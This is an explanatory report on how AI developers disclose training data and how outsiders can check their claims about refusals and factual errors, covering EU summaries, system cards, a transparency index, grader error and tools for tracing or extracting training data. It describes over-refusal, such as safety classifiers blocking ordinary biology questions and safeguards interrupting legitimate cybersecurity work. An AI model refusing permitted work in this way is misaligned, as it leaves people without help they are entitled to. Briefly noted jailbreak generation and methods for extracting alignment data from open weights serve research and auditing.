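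The grades measure how well a developer filled in the EU's form. The section on data processing, which covers the removal of illegal content, requires only a general description, so a developer can score well without explaining what its filters remove. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's summary 90% for transparency on data processing but only 36% on public data sources. AIAL's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) also gives OpenAI's summary 90% for data processing. On synthetic and other data, OpenAI scored 93% and Anthropic 51%. Anthropic had not listed the models that generated its synthetic text.

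AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) lists more specific problems from the August review:

- **Unnamed websites.** No developer had identified the specific sites it crawled, although the form requires a list of domains.
- **Missing versions.** Most developers used Common Crawl but did not specify which of its snapshots. Without that, outsiders can't look up which pages were available to the developer.
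- **Vague wording.** Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a measure to filter illegal content. Readers can't tell from this whether Microsoft actually used it.
- **Documents that are hard to find.** OpenAI linked its summary from a general help page about the AI Act, not from the model's own documentation.
- **Combined summaries.** Google covered families of models in one document, even where it had trained them quite differently.

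The team also found nothing about child sexual abuse material in xAI's answer on illegal content. At that point, MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary, but by December Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek had them too. AIAL, citing the news site Euractiv, says the AI Office is now investigating compliance.

### Three accounts of training

System cards are the other main source of information about commercial models. The data and training section of OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra describes the data in one sentence, which mentions "diverse datasets" and a processing pipeline that, among other things, reduces personal information. The card's overview says Astra is better aligned than its predecessor and attributes this to changes ranging from "the composition of our pre-training data" to the grading of its answers in reinforcement learning.

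OpenAI doesn't explain in the overview what it changed in the pretraining data. It may have removed discussion of AI or added documents about well-behaved AIs, the two methods that Tice and colleagues found helpful, or done something else. Without this information, other developers can't copy the improvement and outsiders can't look for side effects.

According to the card, OpenAI used models that write jailbreaks to produce safety training data, then tested Astra partly on prompts from an attacker model held out of training. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) adds that other models had a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for the company. A model's judgement could therefore have shaped some of Astra's refusals, but it is not clear which ones.

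OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written for the EU, fills some gaps. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, with some data collected as late as August 2026. It generated synthetic data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It also used specialised models, some from other companies, which "may" have generated examples for safety, among other purposes. The summary names only one dataset, Common Crawl.

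The form requires a list of crawled domains, but OpenAI instead describes types of site, such as patent repositories, government resources and "community and general-interest sites". It says it filtered web text for quality and safety but does not say what it counted as unsafe. It also says its measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules and classifiers, but does not confirm that it used either on Astra's data.

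OpenAI ticked "No" for training on users' interactions with the model and "Yes" for training on interactions with its other products, then explained that it may train on conversations in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. Perhaps OpenAI took "the model" to mean Astra itself, which the public had not yet used. A reader who saw only the first answer could easily conclude that OpenAI does not train on chats.

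Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 calls the training data "a proprietary mix" and names only general types of source. Anthropic removed duplicates and filtered the data with classifiers, but the section describing the data doesn't specify what the classifiers looked for. The card says post-training aimed to make the model behave in line with Claude's constitution. Workers hired through outside platforms choose between responses, evaluate safety and try to break the model. The card also reports that the new model abstains less on factual questions than Claude Mythos 5 did, but its description of training is too general to explain the change.

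According to its policy on training data, Anthropic may train its models on conversations flagged for violating its usage policy, as well as those that users submit as feedback or agree to share. Real attempts at misuse could therefore help teach Claude what to refuse. The policy doesn't give the number of such conversations Anthropic uses.

Google's approach is similar. Open Future quotes the main passage on data in the Gemini 3 Pro model card, one long sentence that lists types of data without giving amounts: public datasets, crawled pages, licensed data, user data, material from Google's own business and staff, and synthetic data.

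Apertus is a useful comparison because its developers document each stage in detail. The table is based on the main descriptions of training and, for Astra, the EU summary.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text for pretraining | Over 10 trillion tokens, including later stages | No amount | 15 trillion tokens, then 2 or 4 trillion more |
| Filters | Duplicates, quality, safety, personal information | Duplicates and unspecified classifiers | Opt-outs, toxicity, personal information and others, with documentation |
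| Refusal-style examples for supervised training | No number | No number | About 16,000 |
| Prompts for later safety training | No number | No number | 8,354 |
| Sources of feedback | People and other models | People and other models | Programs and other models, at identified stages |
| Models from intermediate stages | Not public | Not public | Tested after each stage, with results published |

The last row may be the most important for understanding refusals. Most of Apertus's over-refusal appeared after supervised training, so a reader who knew only the number and source of its refusal-style examples would probably have blamed the wrong stage. Even a perfect summary of Astra's data would leave readers with the same problem unless OpenAI also published refusal rates from before and after each training stage.

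Developers can also stop publishing information they once disclosed. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones. The researchers found that Anthropic had stopped giving certain details about contaminated training data, which contain test questions. They still judged that Anthropic revealed more about contamination than OpenAI and Google did in the cards reviewed.

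### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025). IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

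Developers' disclosure declined less than the fall in the average score suggests, because the researchers revised the indicators and raised the standard for several of them. They also added four companies, DeepSeek (which scored 32), Alibaba (26), xAI and Midjourney. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49. Some companies did disclose less, though. AI21 Labs, for example, published how much computing power and energy it used for training in its 2024 disclosures but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14, but the new indicators probably account for part of these drops.

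Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Lower participation directly affects the scores, because much of the improvement in 2024 came from information companies first published in those reports. In 2025, the researchers had to compile Anthropic's and Mistral's reports themselves.

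Training data is still among the subjects companies disclose least about. Of the 20 indicators on data, 12 cover how companies acquire it and only three cover how they process it, so a company could score well on data while saying little about its filters. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests whose results it reports, which makes high scores for factual accuracy harder to trust.

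The five companies that release their models' weights scored higher on average than the other eight. IBM and AI21 Labs account for much of that difference, since DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only about 30. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses also did better, perhaps because business customers can demand answers more effectively than users of free chatbots.

### Reasons for secrecy

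Developers most often cite competition as their reason for not disclosing training data. xAI told a court that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". Goodwin's lawyers describe the choice and processing of data as a model's "secret recipe". They say companies spend heavily to develop it and rivals could use it to copy their methods.

Open Future replies that the major developers all train on largely the same public web, so honest lists of their main websites would look nearly identical and reveal nothing of value. CAIDP objects that xAI is claiming information about material it took from other people as its own secret. In an earlier paper, Open Future (2024) accepted that trade secrets deserve some protection but argued that they should not be a "blanket justification" for withholding information.

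These replies are convincing for the list of websites but less so for the recipe. The Olmo team trained many small models to find a good mix of topics, and a competitor could copy the result at almost no cost. But researchers need the recipe to explain many of a model's errors, and it is the part the EU chose to protect. A developer could still publish the share of text its safety filters removed, how often they removed harmless text, and how many refusals it trained the model on, without revealing the whole mix. IBM's score shows that a commercial company can be very open, though its models don't compete with the most capable ones.

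Lawsuits give developers another reason to disclose little about their data. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. Reddit has also sued the company for allegedly scraping users' comments. AIAL found that none of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits appeared in the summaries it reviewed. Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model*, another law firm's guide, describes developers as increasingly reluctant to disclose their data while copyright holders demand more disclosure.

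The risk of a lawsuit doesn't excuse a developer from the EU law, because the law exists partly to help copyright holders enforce their rights. That risk also has little to do with safety tuning. A developer that hired people to write refusals, or generated them with its own model, would rarely face a copyright claim for disclosing how many there were.

The risk of misuse is a better reason to withhold some details. A full list of a filter's banned terms could help someone write a document that gets past it, and an attacker could use a list of trusted websites to choose where to plant false text. The exact prompts used in safety tuning might reveal which jailbreaks a model was not trained on. But totals, categories and error rates would be much less useful to an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues published the size of their blocklist, the share of documents it removed and its error rate. The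 Olmo team used public datasets of jailbreaks.

The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argues that developers alone should not decide what to disclose. Its brief in the xAI case, which it describes in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), says disclosure helps people make informed choices as consumers and citizens. One of its lawyers said in *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* that the companies "shouldn't also be the ones deciding what the public gets to know". A regulator could avoid part of the conflict by inspecting sensitive details in private, but the AI Office will not check whether a developer trained on specific content. The public therefore still has to trust developers on most claims about data.

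## How outsiders can check claims about refusals and accuracy

An outsider can check some claims about refusals and accuracy with only a user account. Checking others would require the developer's training data and enough computing power to retrain the model.

### What each kind of claim requires

| What the outsider needs | Typical claim | What a check can show |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | "We publish the rules our models follow" | Whether the document exists and what it covers |
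| Access to the model | "Refuses less", "fewer hallucinations" | Whether the claim holds on the outsider's own questions |
| The weights | "Dangerous data removed" | Whether the model lacks the knowledge, and how easily training restores it |
| The training data, and a second model trained without the change | "Safer because of better data" | Whether the data caused the improvement |

Documents are the easiest to check, as the researchers who grade EU training summaries do. But a complete document can still be untrue.

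Anyone with access to a model can test how often it refuses or gets facts wrong. That is how outsiders learned that Claude Fable 5's classifiers were blocking ordinary biology questions. Outside testers usually have to write or find their own questions, because developers keep many of theirs private. If their results differ from the developer's, the developer may have exaggerated, or the two sets of questions may be different.

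OpenAI's claim that it filtered dangerous biology from the pretraining data for gpt-oss is harder to test, but the weights are public, so a tester could train away the refusals and repeat the biology tests from "Deep Ignorance". A high score before any retraining would mean the filter had missed a lot. A low score would be harder to interpret without an unfiltered version for comparison. Checking whether the model trained on particular documents doesn't help much either. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) tested methods that guess this from a model's predictions and found that they barely beat chance in most settings.

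Outsiders cannot currently test OpenAI's claim that changes to its pretraining data helped make GPT-6 Astra better aligned. They would need two models that differ only in their data, like the small ones Tice and colleagues trained. The same is true of OpenAI's claim that it used "rigorous filtering" to limit risks in GPT-5's training data. Outsiders also cannot check claims about real use. For example, only Anthropic has the logs behind its statement that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions.

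### Astra's factual errors

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported that it made "substantially fewer factual errors" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI measured how often a new response contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra did better on both measures, especially at the lowest reasoning settings.

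OpenAI cautions that such error-prone conversations don't show how often Astra is wrong in ordinary use. They can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, but mostly different ones. A tester collects 100 questions that the older model got wrong and asks both models again. The older model might repeat 80 of its mistakes, while the newer one makes about ten. The older model would then appear to make about eight times as many errors, even though the two are equally accurate overall.

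Real models share many weaknesses, so the distortion should be smaller than that. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in its jailbreak tests, where it expected older models to do worse because the attacks were designed to defeat them. The company doesn't say which models the flagged conversations came from, so outsiders can't estimate how much the selection favours Astra over Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) contains a hint that the effect is real. On the same kind of test, Sol made only slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. This pattern would appear if a new model avoided its predecessors' particular mistakes but made nearly as many of its own. The conversations also leave out errors that users didn't notice, which probably include many about obscure subjects.

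OpenAI's description of the Astra test omits the number of conversations, their subjects and the grading method. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives more striking figures from a separate "internal hallucination benchmark", 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" behind those figures. "It doesn't even include the number of test items," they said.

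The benchmark may measure how accurately a model describes its own capabilities rather than what it knows about the world. OpenAI lists it under alignment, and elsewhere in the post describes a test in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to make inaccurate statements about its own capabilities. This is probably the same test, since 12.2 is about 2.9 times 4.2, but OpenAI doesn't confirm it. A reader could easily mistake 4.2% for the share of Astra's factual statements that are false.

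The number of test items determines how much of a score could be due to chance. The margin of error on a score of 4.2% would be about four percentage points either way with 100 items, and just over one point with 1,000.

The figures also changed during the launch. Forlini found from archived copies of the page that the first version gave 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. By the time most people could open the page, the figures were 2% and 9.4%, which made Astra's advantage nearly fivefold. The original figures were back by the next day. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the run. Noise of that size could be as large as the 4.2% score itself, though it would be small relative to a score of 98%. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said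 that late changes are common but that developers should report what they changed.

The best support for OpenAI's claim is an external test by Artificial Analysis (2026), which found that Astra's hallucination rate was 51% at maximum effort, compared with 92% for Sol, with no loss of accuracy. The test uses difficult short questions, so it is better evidence for the direction of the change OpenAI claims than for its size in everyday conversations.

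### Astra's refusals

OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and is also more helpful with legitimate ones. It calls this a "Pareto improvement", meaning neither gain came at the expense of the other. OpenAI is right to report safety and helpfulness together. It also reports that Astra adds fewer excessive or judgemental caveats.

OpenAI presents the result as a chart and doesn't explain in the accompanying text how it chose the legitimate requests or how it scored partial answers. An outsider can test the general claim by sending both models the same borderline prompts, along with a sample of ordinary tasks. Newly written prompts would be better than public sets such as XSTest and OR-Bench.

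An outsider's test may also measure the safeguards around the model, which OpenAI's safety benchmarks exclude. OpenAI warns in the launch post that extra safety checks can interrupt legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. ChatGPT may ask the user to review an action, while the API stops the task. OpenAI reported that the safeguards on the previous generation, GPT-5.6 Sol, already blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than earlier ones and could get in the way of harmless users. Astra could therefore refuse fewer harmless requests than Sol while its safeguards interrupt more of them.

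The claim can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for Astra's successor, on 17 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted the new models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. Someone who chose Astra in September because it refused less would need to test the new version.

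### When the grader is wrong

Checking thousands of long answers by hand is expensive, so developers usually have a model do it. For GPT-5, OpenAI used a grader with web access to find factual errors in responses to prompts typical of ChatGPT. People who judged the claims the grader extracted agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

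The 75% figure doesn't establish that claim, though it may be right, since a model with a search tool can check the twentieth date in a biography more carefully than a person. If two reviewers each marked a random 10% of claims as false without reading them, they would still agree on 82% of the claims (0.9² + 0.1²). To interpret an agreement rate, readers need to know how many claims each side marked as false and which side was right.

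Suppose a share *e* of a model's claims is false. The grader catches a share *c* of the false claims and wrongly flags a share *f* of the true ones. The measured error rate is then

*ce* + *f*(1 − *e*)

If *c* and *f* are the same for both models, the difference between their measured rates is the true difference multiplied by (*c* − *f*). A decent grader with the same faults for both models therefore usually ranks them correctly but understates the improvement. The comparison becomes unreliable if the grader misses more of one model's mistakes, for instance because it shares that model's false beliefs. In these invented examples, *f* is 5%:

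| | True error rates, old and new model | False claims caught, old and new model | Measured error rates | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model makes half as many errors | 10%, 5% | 80%, 80% | 12.5%, 8.75% | 30% |
| New model is no better | 10%, 10% | 80%, 50% | 12.5%, 9.5% | 24% |

A real halving of errors and no improvement at all look almost alike.

Some of the GPT-5 results are easier for outsiders to check because OpenAI used public prompt sets and published its grading prompts. The two sets, LongFact and FActScore, ask for detailed answers about subjects such as people and places. OpenAI had o3 list the factual claims in each response and look them up online. GPT-5 Thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3. Using o3 as the grader should, if anything, have favoured o3, since a model is likely to miss errors it would make itself.

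On SimpleQA, which uses short questions, the improvement was much smaller than the fivefold reduction in errors on another test. Without web access, GPT-5 Thinking gave wrong answers to 40% of the questions, compared with 46% for o3, and their accuracy was almost the same.

OpenAI has also cited grader error as a reason to discount an unfavourable result. In its forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found some increases in unwanted behaviour but wasn't very concerned, partly because fabricated facts were rare and the model that detected them was known to be less precise. This reasoning is fair, since a less precise grader raises more false alarms. But outsiders would need a sample of the graded answers to judge whether OpenAI was right to trust one grader and doubt the other.

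### When the test changes

Developers change their tests over time, partly because old ones become too easy. By GPT-5, OpenAI's models scored close to perfect on its standard set of disallowed requests, so it added a test with harder conversations. For GPT-5.6, it merged the categories "hate" and "harassment" and renamed "violence" as "gore". OpenAI warns that readers generally shouldn't compare Astra's scores with those in earlier cards, because the policies, graders and data have changed. An older model's score in a new table may also come from a later version of that model than the one tested earlier.

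These are sensible reasons to change a test, but the changes mean that nobody can combine the cards into a record of progress from GPT-5 to Astra. Developers could fix this by running at least one old model on the new test and the new model on the old test. Outside testers such as Artificial Analysis have the same problem when they update their tests.

Setup errors can also change test scores. On 22 September, OpenAI revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. HealthBench is public, so an outsider could have repeated the test and noticed a difference, but nobody outside OpenAI could do that with the internal hallucination benchmark.

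A newer method avoids some of these problems by using a random sample of past conversations. OpenAI takes ChatGPT conversations from users who allow their data to be used, replaces the last reply with one from the unreleased model, and has another model label the result. For Sol, OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy. To check the method, it regenerated GPT-5.5's own replies and compared the rates with those in real use. The typical error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

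This is a much better guide to everyday behaviour than a set of flagged mistakes. But OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the method too much. Outsiders can't check any of the forecasts unless OpenAI also publishes the rates it later observes.

### Claims tested by regulators and researchers

Regulators can demand information that ordinary testers can't get. In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarised patients' conditions for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. The state attorney general's office said its investigation found that the company's accuracy figures were likely inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals.

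Even if it found no severe errors, a company would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries to be 95% confident that the rate of such errors was below one in 100,000. It would also need a definition of "severe" that its customers understood.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figures, and it paid no penalty. The case didn't establish the software's true error rate. Under the settlement, if Pieces uses any such measure in its marketing, it must either explain how the measure is defined and calculated or have an independent auditor support the claim. It must also tell customers about known limitations and the type of data used to train its products. Many launch announcements lack this kind of explanation.

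In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested companies' claims about AI legal research tools, which search a database of cases and statutes before answering. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and Thomson Reuters had claimed that its approach avoided hallucinations. The researchers wrote just over 200 questions, registered their plan in advance so that they couldn't adjust it to suit the results, and graded the answers by hand.

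The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. Lexis+ AI gave accurate and complete answers to 65% of questions, and Westlaw's tool to 42%. Some questions contained a false premise. One asked why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in the case that legalised same-sex marriage across the United States. She had joined the majority, but one tool accepted the premise.

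Part of the dispute was about the meaning of "hallucination". The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. A tool could link only to real cases, as LexisNexis had promised, and still hallucinate by this definition. Two human graders agreed on about 85% of answers, which is better than the 75% for GPT-5's grader but still leaves some doubt about individual results. Thomson Reuters let the team test Westlaw's tool only after they had published results for another of its products. The products have changed since those tests in 2024, so the percentages are no longer current. But the study shows how a small team can disprove a broad marketing claim without seeing weights or training data.

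Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI over safety on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. These are allegations, and examples of harmful conversations can't by themselves establish how common such conversations are. If the cases go far enough, the states could demand OpenAI's internal test results and compare them with its public statements.

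### Tracing an answer to its training data

Outsiders can search the training data of a fully open model themselves. Ai2 released a tool for this in 2025, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues describe in *OLMoTrace*. The tool finds every stretch of an OLMo model's response that appears word for word in the model's more than four trillion tokens of training data. It keeps the longest and most distinctive matches, retrieves the documents that contain them, and ranks those documents by relevance to the conversation. A prebuilt index lets it do this within seconds. The search also covers post-training data, so it can find example answers that the model imitated.

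A match proves that the words were in the training data. If an OLMo model gives a wrong date in a distinctive sentence, a user may find the same sentence on a web page or in a fine-tuning example. But the model might have given the same answer without that document, and Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer or as evidence that the answer is true. The lack of a match also does not prove that the model invented the statement, because the model could have learned the fact from pages that worded it differently.

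Refusals are especially hard to trace this way. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" appears in so many training examples that finding them reveals little about why the model refused a particular request. The user could instead search the data for prompts similar to the request and check whether refusals followed them. That might suggest a cause, which a researcher could test by removing those examples and retraining the model.

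Influence functions estimate the effect of removing or adding a document without the cost of retraining. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. If training gives a document *d* a small extra weight *ε*, the log-probability of answer *y* to prompt *x* changes by approximately

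*ε* ∇log p(y | x) · H⁻¹∇log p(d)

This resembles the earlier formula for how refusals spread, but adds H, which describes how sharply the training loss curves around the current weights. The method comes closer to identifying causes than text matching does, but it is only an approximation. It requires both the weights and the data, so outsiders can use it on Olmo or Apertus but not on Astra or Claude.

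### Recovering tuning data from open weights

Outsiders can sometimes recover post-training data that a developer never published. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated one method in *Extracting alignment data in open models*. During post-training, developers usually teach a chat model to recognise special markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's. When the researchers gave a model only the marker that opens a user's turn, it often wrote prompts and answers very similar to its post-training examples.

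The researchers tested this on open models whose tuning data are public, including OLMo 2, so they could compare the recovered examples with the real ones. Many of the recovered examples had the same meaning as a real one but different wording or numbers. The researchers estimate that counting only near-identical text would have missed at least nine-tenths of them. A base model trained on the recovered examples regained a meaningful part of the original chat model's performance.

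Training examples reproduced by a model such as gpt-oss could give outsiders a rough idea of the kinds of requests that OpenAI trained it to refuse and the style of the refusals. They couldn't establish how many such examples there were, because a model doesn't reproduce its examples in proportion. Without the original data, a tester also couldn't tell a remembered example from one the model made up in the same style. A distinctive passage that matched a public safety dataset would be stronger evidence, although the developer might have got the passage from the output of another model trained on that dataset.

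In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) compare a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, then search a large public collection for texts that would have moved the weights in the same direction. In one experiment, they looked for texts that could teach a model to sort news articles by subject. A model trained on the texts they found was 80% accurate, compared with 65% for randomly chosen texts and 88% for the real training data.

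The method finds data that would have a similar effect, which may not be the data the developer used. It also requires the weights from before and after tuning, and some developers release only the finished model. An outsider who has both versions can learn more about refusals by sending the same requests to each.
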